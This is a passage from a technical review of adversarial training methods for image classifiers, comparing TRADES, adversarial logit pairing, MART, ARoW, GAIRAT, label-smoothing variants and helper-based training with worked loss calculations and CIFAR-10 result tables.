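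4. Add the clean cross-entropy to $\beta$ times the divergence at the final $x'$, and update the weights by gradient descent on the sum.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten attack steps of size 0.007 and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

TRADES uses the label only in the clean cross-entropy in step 4. Unlike the attack in PGD-AT, the attack in step 3 does not use it. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that TRADES generates the data whose predicted distribution differs most from the clean one, instead of the most adversarial data. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) likens the penalty to virtual adversarial training, an earlier regulariser that also penalises the sensitivity of the output to small input changes. Since the penalty needs no label, TRADES extends naturally to unlabelled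 images.

### A worked example

Take three classes and an image whose true class is 1. The clean prediction is $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. On the perturbed image the network predicts $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$, so the attack has changed its answer to class 2. With natural logarithms:

- The clean term is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$.
- The divergence is $0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.208$.
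- The loss at $\beta = 6$ is $0.357 + 6 \times 0.208$, or about 1.61.

On this perturbed image, PGD-AT would use the target $(1, 0, 0)$ and have a loss of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.916$. The TRADES penalty is zero when the perturbed prediction matches $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. Reversing the KL arguments would give a divergence of 0.234 and a TRADES loss of about 1.76.

Now suppose another perturbation within the budget makes the network more confident of the correct class, with a prediction of $(0.95, 0.04, 0.01)$. Its divergence from the clean prediction is 0.338, higher than that of the perturbation that fooled the network. An attack that maximises divergence would therefore select this harmless perturbation over the earlier one, although an attack that uses the label would reject it.

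The example also shows how the penalty can reduce clean accuracy. The algorithm differentiates the penalty through both predictions, so gradient descent moves each towards the other. The clean term contributes $-0.30$ to the derivative of the loss with respect to the clean image's logit for class 1, which is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The penalty at $\beta = 6$ contributes $+1.47$, so descent on the sum would lower the logit and make the network less confident of the right answer on the clean image. The two contributions cancel here at a $\beta$ of about 1.2. A real update changes shared weights and cannot move the logits independently, so these derivatives show only the direction in which the loss acts.

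### The weight sweep and the original results

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20-step PGD:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained rises steeply along this curve. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 4.3 points of clean accuracy. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6.0 points and loses 5.3, and the last step, from 4 to 5, adds 0.4 and loses 1.2. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy rises from 91.1% to 95.7% over the same range of weights, while clean accuracy falls only from 99.4% to 99.2%.

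A sweep like this shows that $\beta$ controls the trade-off, but not that TRADES offers a better one than PGD-AT. At $\beta = 4$, the TRADES network performs very similarly to the PGD-AT ResNet-18 that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained in 2024, which had the same clean accuracy and 50.3% accuracy under 100-step PGD. The comparison is rough because the training schedules and choice of checkpoint may differ, but it doesn't suggest a large advantage for TRADES.

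The original comparison looked much more favourable. For it, Zhang and colleagues used WideResNet-34-10, a far larger network, again with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| Clean loss plus a labelled loss on PGD examples | 85.3% | 45.9% |
| Clean loss plus a match to the prediction under random noise | 94.6% | 0.2% |
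| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.9% | 56.6% |

At $\beta = 1$, TRADES beat the PGD-AT network on both measures, and at $\beta = 6$ it lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy and gained 9.6 points of robust accuracy. The method in the noise-matching row also trains the network to give similar outputs on two versions of an image, but it draws the second version at random, and it produced almost no robustness. Consistency therefore becomes useful when training searches for the perturbation that breaks it.

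Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES at $\beta = 6$ only to 56.4%, so the result didn't depend on stopping the attack early. Some other attacks in the same evaluation were far too weak to be informative, such as Zhang and colleagues' version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which left the network with 81.2% accuracy. They also used TRADES to win the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, against about 2,000 submissions. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and attackers saw only the predicted labels. The average perturbation needed to fool the winning entry was 11.4% larger than for the runner-up.

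Early stopping removed TRADES's lead over PGD-AT, but TRADES is still competitive and has an explicit control for the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A year before TRADES, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had also tied the clean and perturbed outputs together. They argued that ordinary adversarial training gives both versions of an image the same label but never tells the network that the two are closer to each other than to any other image of that class. Their method, ALP, adds a pairing term to the adversarial training loss $J$:

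$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(z(x_i),\, z(x_i')\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the vector of logits, $m$ is the number of images in the batch, and $L$ is an $\ell_2$ loss. The extra term is multiplied by $\lambda$, whereas in TRADES it is divided by $\lambda$. The loss $J$ includes cross-entropy against the labels on both the clean and the perturbed images.

Unlike TRADES, ALP uses an attack that raises the classification loss instead of the gap between the two outputs. ALP also compares logits instead of probabilities. If two logit vectors in a three-class problem are equal, adding 3 to every logit in one of them leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the KL divergence stays at zero, but the squared distance between the vectors becomes 27.

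Kannan and colleagues reported that ALP gave 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 3.9% for training on a mixture of clean and PGD examples. The attackers had full access to the network and a budget of 16/255. All of the attacks were targeted, meaning they tried to produce one particular wrong class, and none used more than ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released ALP network a few months later. They first ran the evaluation code that came with it, and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 substantially reduced accuracy. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. This attack made the network predict the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

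Plots of the loss around test images help explain the gap between 27.9% and 0.6%. ALP sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image. Gradient steps made slower progress there, so a short attack stopped before it succeeded. At this budget, the ALP network and an ordinarily trained network both had roughly 0% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues also noted that ALP departs from the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues by including a loss on clean images and by training on targeted attacks. The clean loss alone cannot explain the failure, because TRADES also has one and kept 53.1% accuracy in the AutoAttack evaluation of Croce and Hein. Targeted training is a more plausible explanation. An attack aimed at one class can miss an easier misclassification into another, so the network trains on examples weaker than the worst case.

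The refutation has a limit. Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding but told Engstrom and colleagues that different, unreleased networks had produced the published figures. The released network had also trained its classification loss on clean images only, whereas the paper mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, therefore tested several versions on three data sets. They searched over the attack's step size and number of steps and restarted it many times from random points. On CIFAR-10, with a small ResNet-20 and a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, they found:

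| Training | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | 400-step PGD, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing (a penalty on large logits) | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Clean loss plus ALP | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half clean, half PGD examples | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same plus ALP | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| PGD examples only | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| The same plus ALP | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

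Logit squeezing ranked first under the short attack but had almost no robustness left under the long one. ALP did better, keeping a gain of about three points when half the training examples were clean, but no gain when all of them were adversarial. The version with only a clean classification loss, which is the closest to TRADES in structure, did as well as any other.

On Tiny ImageNet, the stronger attack cut the accuracy of a released ALP network from 31.8% to 3.6%. Adding ALP to fully adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5%, a difference of two images in the 1,000-image test set, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether even the remaining gains come from real robustness or from a loss surface that still hinders the attack.

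### When the clean prediction is wrong

Unlike a label, a clean prediction is an unreliable target when the network misclassifies the clean image. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, lists this as a problem of TRADES, because the penalty pulls the clean and perturbed outputs together whether or not the clean prediction is correct.

Suppose that the true class is again 1, but the clean prediction is $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$ and the perturbed one is $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$, so the perturbation has moved the prediction towards the right answer. PGD-AT would raise the 0.4 further, whereas the TRADES penalty, acting on the perturbed prediction, lowers it towards 0.2. This effect works against the label. The loss as a whole still doesn't teach the wrong class, because the cross-entropy, now 1.61, pushes the clean prediction towards class 1, and the penalty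 also moves the clean prediction towards the better perturbed one.

In *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) argue that such matching gives the network wrong guidance and can reduce robustness. They split test images into an easier and a harder half by how well the network performed on the clean versions. For an adversarially trained network, accuracy fell faster on the harder half as the attack grew stronger. This supports the claim that poor clean predictions are associated with poor robustness, but it doesn't establish that matching causes the harm, since images near a decision boundary would show the same pattern under any training method.

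A more direct experiment points partly the other way. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, which introduced the TRADES variant MART, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT. The network misclassified 13% of the clean training images. They then retrained it, changing the treatment of either these images or an equally large group of correctly classified ones. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced robust accuracy, while doing the same to the other group had little effect. Adding a KL penalty between clean and perturbed predictions raised robust accuracy when applied to either group, but more for the misclassified images.

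Matching a wrong prediction can therefore be useful. Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest that an image the network misclassifies even without a perturbation may be too hard to learn from the adversarial loss alone, and that a stable output is a more attainable goal. But in their experiment the penalty was added to a cross-entropy loss that also trained the network to assign the perturbed image its correct label. TRADES has no such term, so the result doesn't show that its penalty is harmless on these images. The size of the problem also depends on the network. The PGD-AT network of Yang and colleagues classified 99.8% of its clean training images correctly, which would leave very few wrong targets by the end of training.

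## How loss terms are combined, weighted and kept from interfering

TRADES gives its penalty the same weight for every image, measures the gap between two predictions with the KL divergence, and lets the penalty change both predictions. Later methods alter each of these choices. Researchers have focused mostly on the weights because some images are far easier to attack than others.

### MART: a larger penalty where the clean prediction is poor

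Wang, Zou and colleagues built MART (misclassification aware adversarial training) on their finding that misclassified training images matter most for robustness. They start by counting errors. A misclassified image counts once if the network gets its perturbed version wrong, and again if the perturbation changes the predicted class. For a correctly classified image these two events are the same, so only one of them counts. Replacing the counts with smooth functions gives the loss for one image:

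$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\big(1 - \max_{k\ne y} p_k(x')\big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The first term is the PGD-AT loss. The second is a margin term, which grows as the strongest wrong class gains probability. The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ is a soft indicator of whether the network misclassifies the clean image.

In the three-class example, the clean prediction is $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, the perturbed one is $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ and class 1 is correct. PGD-AT has a loss of 0.916. MART adds a margin term of $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ and, with $\lambda = 5$, a penalty of $5 \times 0.3 \times 0.208 = 0.313$, for a total of about 1.92. If the clean prediction had given class 1 a probability of only 0.2, the penalty's factor of 0.3 would have been 0.8.

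A wrong clean prediction is less of a problem as a target in MART than in TRADES, because MART uses the label in its attack. The attack lowers the probability of the correct class, so the perturbed prediction is usually worse than the clean one. If the correct class has probability 0.2 on the clean image and 0.1 on the perturbed image, matching the two predictions raises the 0.1.

The strength of the attack on misclassified training images seems to matter little for final robustness. When Wang, Zou and colleagues perturbed those images with a single gradient step and all others with PGD, robustness barely changed. Using the single step on an equally large group of correctly classified images instead tended to reduce it.

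Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, compared several weighting schemes on CIFAR-10. They used a WideResNet-34-10, averaged the weights over the later epochs of training, and ran each method three times:

| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% |
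| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% |
| MART | 83.17% | 57.84% | 51.84% |
| GAIRAT | 85.44% | 67.27% | 46.41% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% |

MART beats PGD-AT slightly under PGD but is 2.1 points behind under AutoAttack and 3.9 points behind on clean images. MART has 56.30% accuracy against a PGD variant in AutoAttack that raises the cross-entropy, but 51.87% when the same variant raises a loss based on ratios of logit differences. Yang, Kong and Kim take this gap as a sign of gradient masking. The low clean accuracy is less surprising, since MART has no cross-entropy term on the clean image.

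These figures come from developers of a competing method, and MART was sensitive to their set-up. It did badly with weight averaging at the usual weight decay, so they used a lower weight decay for the table. Without weight averaging, MART reached 50.95% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.35% for PGD-AT and 53.16% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it beat PGD-AT by a point under AutoAttack but lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy.

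### ARoW: a larger penalty where the attack succeeds

ARoW, the method that Yang, Kong and Kim propose, takes its weight from the perturbed prediction instead of the clean one. The TRADES derivation discards the label when it bounds the boundary error, and ARoW keeps part of it. Let $F(x)$ be the predicted class, and let $z(x)$ be a permitted perturbation of $x$ that changes this class whenever one exists. Then

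$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} \le \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \Pr\big[F(X) \ne F(z(X)) \text{ and } p_Y(z(X)) < \tfrac12\big]$$

A class with more than half of the probability is always the one predicted, so when the prediction on $z(X)$ is wrong, the correct class has at most half. The bound therefore covers every successful attack, apart from exact ties, and omits perturbations that leave the correct class with more than half. For two classes, it equals the robust error.

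To get a trainable loss, Yang, Kong and Kim replace the condition on $p_Y$ with $2(1 - p_y(x'))$ and the change of class with the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{smooth}}\big(p(x), y\big) + 2\lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x')\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The clean term uses label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. On CIFAR-10, the correct class keeps 0.82. Yang, Kong and Kim acknowledge that the resulting loss is no longer an upper bound on the robust error, because the KL divergence can be below 1 when the predicted class changes. In the three-class example, the divergence is 0.208.

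With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 3$, the penalty's weight is at most 6, the constant that TRADES uses. The perturbation that fools the network in the example gets a weight of 3.6, so its penalty is 0.75, compared with 1.25 in TRADES. The harmless perturbation that raised the correct class to 0.95 gets a weight of 0.3, so its penalty is 0.10, compared with 2.03 in TRADES.

Label smoothing explains part of ARoW's lead in the table. When TRADES uses it too, TRADES rises to 86.33% clean accuracy and 54.66% under AutoAttack, which leaves ARoW ahead by 1.3 points on clean images and 0.5 under AutoAttack. The lead under AutoAttack also depends on weight averaging. Without it, ARoW scores 52.95% and TRADES 53.16%, but ARoW still leads by 2.1 points on clean images.

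A sweep of $\lambda$ on a ResNet-18 compares the trade-off more fairly. At $\lambda = 2.5$, ARoW matches the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES (49.7% against 49.6%) and has higher clean accuracy (85.3% against 82.4%). At $\lambda = 5$, it matches the clean accuracy of TRADES and is 1.7 points more robust. Yang, Kong and Kim chose all their checkpoints by robust accuracy on the test set, which inflates the figures somewhat for every method.

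The gains are also larger on the most vulnerable images than on the least vulnerable, as expected from the weighting. Yang, Kong and Kim sorted the test images into four groups by the probability that a PGD-AT network gave the correct class under attack. In the group below 0.3, ARoW classified 357 images correctly under 10-step PGD, and TRADES classified 317. In the group above 0.7, the counts were 3,529 and 3,524. Clean accuracy on the worst class rose from 67.1% to 74.5%, because classes with low accuracy tend to contain more of the vulnerable images.

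MART's weight is harder to justify. Yang, Kong and Kim derived another bound in which the penalty's weight is $p_y(x)$, the opposite of MART's $1 - p_y(x)$. Training with this reversed weight gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 54.8% under the attack on logit ratios, well above MART on both. They conclude that MART's weighting is probably suboptimal. But the reversed version also replaces MART's labelled loss on perturbed images with a smoothed loss on clean ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight.

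### GAIRAT: weights based on distance to the boundary

GAIRAT changes the weight of the whole PGD-AT loss. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced it, argues that a network trained on the highest-loss perturbations learns to prevent such perturbations from arising, so training needs explicit weights to keep treating images differently. The method estimates an image's distance from the decision boundary by counting the PGD steps $\kappa$ needed to change its class. In the form that Yang, Kong and Kim use, with at most $T$ steps, the weight is

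$$w = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \tanh\big(5(1 - 2\kappa/T)\big)\Big)$$

With $T = 10$, an image that is first misclassified after three steps gets a weight of 0.98, and one first misclassified after seven gets 0.02. An image still classified correctly after all ten steps gets about 0.00005, so it has almost no influence on that update.

In the original tests, GAIRAT had 53.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, about seven points above its PGD-AT baseline. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained it on CIFAR-10 alone and changed the attack only by multiplying the logits by 10 before converting them to probabilities. Accuracy fell to 43.9%. The multiplication cannot change which logit is largest, so it affects only the search for a perturbation.

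Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to gradients that the scaling restores. Scaling also changes the direction of the attack. Cross-entropy PGD raises the logit of each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability, so if two wrong classes have probabilities of 0.33 and 0.31, the attack pushes toward both almost equally. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the ratio of their probabilities from 1.06 to 1.87, so the attack pushes harder toward the more probable class. This would help against a network with nearly flat predictions.

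The scaled attack was weaker than the ordinary attack on the PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues, leaving 52.6% accuracy instead of 46.7%, so it isn't stronger in general. Adding steps didn't have the same effect as scaling, since 200 small PGD steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on their retrained network, but Yang, Kong and Kim later ran it on one of their own. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 67.3% under PGD to 46.4% under AutoAttack, 7.6 points below PGD-AT. AutoAttack's gradient-free component alone reduced it to 55.2%. That component uses only the network's outputs, so PGD should have been the stronger attack, and the fact that it was weaker is good evidence of gradient masking.

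An earlier GAIRAT network kept 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, but it was trained with extra images. In the comparison by Yang, Kong and Kim, a TRADES-based network trained with 500,000 extra images reached 59.6%, so GAIRAT's 59% didn't require any benefit from its reweighting.

### Which images should count for more?

MART, ARoW and GAIRAT all put more weight on vulnerable images. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, recommend the opposite. They track how well the network resists attacks on each training image with a running average:

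$$c^t = \alpha\, c^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, p_y(x')$$

They call the 30% of images with the lowest values accuracy-crucial and the 30% with the highest robustness-crucial. They then trained networks with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and, from the first cut in the learning rate, changed the weight of one loss term for one group at a time:

| Change | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| More clean loss on hard images (1 to 1.5) | Clean accuracy rises, robust overfitting becomes severe |
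| Less clean loss on hard images (1 to 0.5) | Robust overfitting eases, clean accuracy drops sharply |
| More or less clean loss on easy images | Little change |
| Less penalty on hard images (6 to 4) | Clean accuracy rises at a low cost in robustness |
| More penalty on easy images (6 to 18) | Robust accuracy rises at a low cost in clean accuracy |

Here the hard images are crucial for accuracy and the easy ones for robustness. Based on the last two rows, Ge and colleagues rank all training images by $c$ and increase the TRADES weight linearly from a minimum for the hardest image to a maximum for the easiest. They report that this improves both clean and robust accuracy and reduces robust overfitting, whereas MART and GAIRAT overfit more than TRADES.

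The disagreement with ARoW is partly about timing. Ge and colleagues changed the loss weights when robust overfitting sets in, which is when extra emphasis on hard images does the most harm. ARoW's lead under AutoAttack appeared only with averaging of model weights, which counteracts overfitting. ARoW also never exceeds the TRADES weight at its usual setting. It mainly reduces the penalty on easy images, where the divergence is small anyway, so it emphasizes hard images less than its name suggests. Neither group compared the two rules directly.

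*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, supports the view that hard images cause overfitting. They removed 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and trained a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD-AT on the rest. Their robust accuracy is under adaptive auto attack, a faster relative of AutoAttack:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
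| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing a fifth of the data made the network more robust but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. In a related test, Lee and colleagues trained networks on only 10,000 images. Ordinary training on the hardest images reached 77.6% clean accuracy, almost as much as on the easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images reached 19.9% clean accuracy and 8.7% robust accuracy, the latter below the 10% expected from random guessing. Hard images thus contain patterns that generalise but fail under attack.

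In another experiment from the same paper, a network adversarially trained without the 5,000 hardest images got practically none of them right under attack, but it did much better on withheld easy images. When the training set included the hardest images, robust accuracy on them reached up to 100%, because the network had memorised them.

In their theory, normal examples have one strong feature and many weak ones, while hard examples have weak features and a memorisation feature that is strong in training but weak on new data. Adversarial training ignores the weak features and divides its weight between the strong feature and the memorisation feature according to the numbers of normal and hard examples. By Theorem 6, adding hard examples lowers both clean and robust accuracy on new normal examples.

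Both this theorem and its companion result about hard test examples, theorem 7, require the classifier to have a non-zero bias. On a normal example the memorisation feature is zero, so the classifier's score is the strong feature times its weight, plus the bias. If the bias is zero, shrinking the weight never changes the sign of the score, and the extra hard examples do no harm. Since zero is the natural bias for two symmetric, equally likely classes, the experiments are better evidence than the theorems.

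Because the right number of images to remove varies with the data set and the budget, Lee and colleagues prefer to soften the labels. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing or DPLS, works as follows:

1. Train normally for 90 epochs and record how often the network misclassifies each clean training image.
2. Rescale these error counts so that the easiest image has difficulty 0 and the hardest has difficulty 1.
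3. For the rest of training, give the correct class a target of $1 - (1-\lambda)s$, where $s$ is the difficulty, and divide the remainder equally among the other classes.

If $\lambda$ is 0.6, for example, an image of medium difficulty has a target of 0.8 for its correct class. With PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, DPLS raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0% and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Uniform label smoothing with the same average strength reached only 52.0% robust accuracy, so it matters which images get the softer labels.

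DPLS helps less when the baseline already has some protection against overfitting. It added 1.1 points to TRADES and about half a point to a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights. This pattern and the lower training accuracy in the DPLS runs suggest that DPLS helps mostly by reducing memorisation.

### Changing the distance between predictions

The KL divergence has a less obvious role than the weights, but it affects both the attack and the update. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to the usual robust error because it demands that the label distribution at $x$ also hold at every nearby $x'$. Even a perfect model of the data fails this test if the true probabilities change within the budget. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, compares the model with the true distribution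 at the perturbed point itself:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} D\big(p_{\text{true}}(x'),\, p(x')\big)$$

In the interval example with alternating labels, the Bayes classifier has the worst possible robust error under the usual definition but a SCORE of zero. SCORE removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness by changing the definition of robust error, which doesn't make a network harder to fool. Whether it is the right standard depends on whether small perturbations can change the correct answer, which they rarely do for photographs at the usual perturbation budget.

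Nobody knows the true probabilities at $x'$, so training needs a substitute. If $D$ is a true distance, the triangle inequality provides one:

$$D\big(p_{\text{true}}(x'), p(x')\big) \le D\big(p_{\text{true}}(x), p(x')\big) + D\big(p_{\text{true}}(x), p_{\text{true}}(x')\big)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network, and the label at $x$ gives an estimate of the first. The KL divergence doesn't satisfy this inequality. For example, the divergences from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.25, 0.75)$ and from there to $(0.1, 0.9)$ are 0.144 and 0.092, which add up to 0.236, but the direct divergence is 0.511. Pang and colleagues therefore train with a squared error between probability vectors, whose square root is a distance and so satisfies the inequality.

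This also changes which perturbation the attack selects. In the three-class example, the squared distance is 0.180 for the perturbation that fools the network and 0.096 for the harmless one. The KL divergence ranks them in the opposite order, because it rises sharply when a small probability becomes even smaller, while the squared error depends only on the size of the change. On CIFAR-10 with generated extra images, the squared error improved clean accuracy by about one point and accuracy under AutoAttack by a few tenths of a point over a comparable network trained with the KL penalty.

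Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, keep the KL divergence but separate its effects on the two predictions. Let $a$ be the logits for the clean image and $b$ those for the perturbed one. The gradient with respect to $b$ is $p(x') - p(x)$, exactly as for cross-entropy with the clean prediction as a fixed soft label. The gradient with respect to $a$ is the same as that of a weighted squared error between logit differences:

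$$\tfrac14 \sum_{j,k} p_j(x)\,p_k(x)\,\big[(a_j - a_k) - (b_j - b_k)\big]^2$$

Here the weights $p_j(x)p_k(x)$ and the perturbed logits count as constants. In the example, the gradient for $b$ is $(-0.3, 0.3, 0)$, so training raises the class 1 score on the perturbed image and lowers the class 2 score by the same amount. The derivative for the first clean logit is $0.14 \times 1.476 + 0.07 \times 0.560 = 0.246$, one sixth of the 1.47 that the TRADES penalty contributes at $\beta = 6$.

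This decoupled form, DKL, trains a network in the same way as the original KL divergence. The improved version, IKL, makes the squared error also act on the perturbed logits and takes its weights from average predictions for the whole class, because a single prediction may be wrong. The gain on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was again a few tenths of a point.

### Conflicting gradients and mixed statistics

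In the three-class example, the clean loss and the TRADES penalty pull the clean prediction in nearly opposite directions. The gradient with respect to the clean logits is $(-0.30, 0.20, 0.10)$ for the cross-entropy and $(0.25, -0.22, -0.02)$ for the KL divergence, and their cosine similarity is $-0.97$.

A stop-gradient removes this conflict by treating the clean prediction as a constant in the penalty, so the clean logits receive gradients only from the clean loss. In Cui and colleagues' terms, this deletes the weighted squared error and keeps the soft-label cross-entropy. But both losses still depend on the same network weights, so an update that improves the perturbed prediction can harm the clean one.

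Conflict can also arise in batch normalisation, a layer that shifts and rescales each internal signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the current batch. For test images, it uses running averages from training. Suppose a signal has a mean of 0 on clean images and 1 on perturbed images, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. After normalisation, the clean half has a mean of $-0.45$ and a standard deviation of 0.89. Later layers therefore receive signals normalised with statistics that fit neither kind of image.

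Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) had addressed this problem in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, but to raise clean accuracy rather than robustness. During training, their method, AdvProp, passes perturbed images through an auxiliary set of normalisation layers and clean images through the main set. Both kinds of image share all other weights, and the auxiliary layers are not needed at test time. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points, so training on adversarial examples does not always reduce clean accuracy.

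Choosing the normalisation is harder for a robust classifier, because its inputs aren't labelled as clean or perturbed. One set of layers has to handle both, and an evaluation must attack the network through that same set. Otherwise the network could appear robust only because the attack didn't match the deployed network.

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2025) combine both remedies in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They penalise differences between the internal representations of the clean and perturbed images rather than their output probabilities. They reduce the gradient conflict with a stop-gradient on the clean side and a small additional network called a predictor, and use separate normalisation layers during training to handle the mixed statistics. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than earlier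 methods that penalise such differences.

IKL does nearly the opposite of this method. It keeps the gradient on the clean prediction and adds a matching one on the perturbed prediction, while Waseda and colleagues stop the gradient on the clean side. Both report improvements, but IKL acts on outputs and the other method on internal representations, and each also changes something else. Testing the stop-gradient alone would require two otherwise identical TRADES runs, with $\beta$ tuned separately for each, because removing half of the penalty's gradient also changes the penalty's effective weight.

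## Helper examples: inputs perturbed past the boundary, with changed labels

TRADES and its relatives use perturbed images to push the decision boundary away from the training data, but none has a term that stops the boundary from moving further than the perturbation budget requires. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) adds such a term. Its method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), moves each training image twice as far as the attack does and trains the network to assign the moved image a different class. A workshop version appeared in 2021 as *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*.

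### The excess margin

The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest point where the network's decision changes. HAT depends on a version of this that looks in one direction only. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, define the margin of $x$ along a unit vector $v$ as

$$m(x, v) = \min |a| \quad \text{such that } x + a v \text{ lies on the decision boundary}$$

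To be robust at $x$, a network needs a decision boundary that lies outside the permitted perturbations in every direction. Moving the boundary far beyond them in some direction doesn't improve robust accuracy at that perturbation budget, but the region assigned to the class of $x$ may then include clean images of another class.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli tracked how the decision boundary moved during adversarial training along the directions in which the network was initially vulnerable. They found that training increases the margin along some of these directions more than robustness requires, and they attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this excess.

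Liang and colleagues studied the same problem by training networks with PGD-AT at a range of budgets. As the training budget grew, robust accuracy rose by less and less while clean accuracy kept falling. They attribute this to using one budget for all images. An image close to the boundary, perturbed by the full amount, can land among the clean images of another class, and training then bends the boundary around it. Wang, Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the more complicated boundary to requiring equal consistency around every image, even one near the edge of its class.

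A conflict between the classes under attack would also produce falling clean accuracy and diminishing robust gains, so the budget experiment doesn't show that excess margin is the cause. A better test is to limit the margin and see whether clean accuracy recovers.

### How HAT forms and labels the helper

HAT needs a second network of the ordinary kind, trained only on clean images and then frozen. One training step on an image $x$ with label $y$ goes as follows:

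1. Run the TRADES attack on the network in training to find a perturbation $r$ within the budget.
2. Form the helper $\tilde{x} = x + 2r$.
3. Give the frozen network the adversarial image $x + r$, and take the class it predicts as the helper's label $\tilde{y}$.
4. Add a cross-entropy term for the helper to the TRADES loss, and update the weights on the sum:

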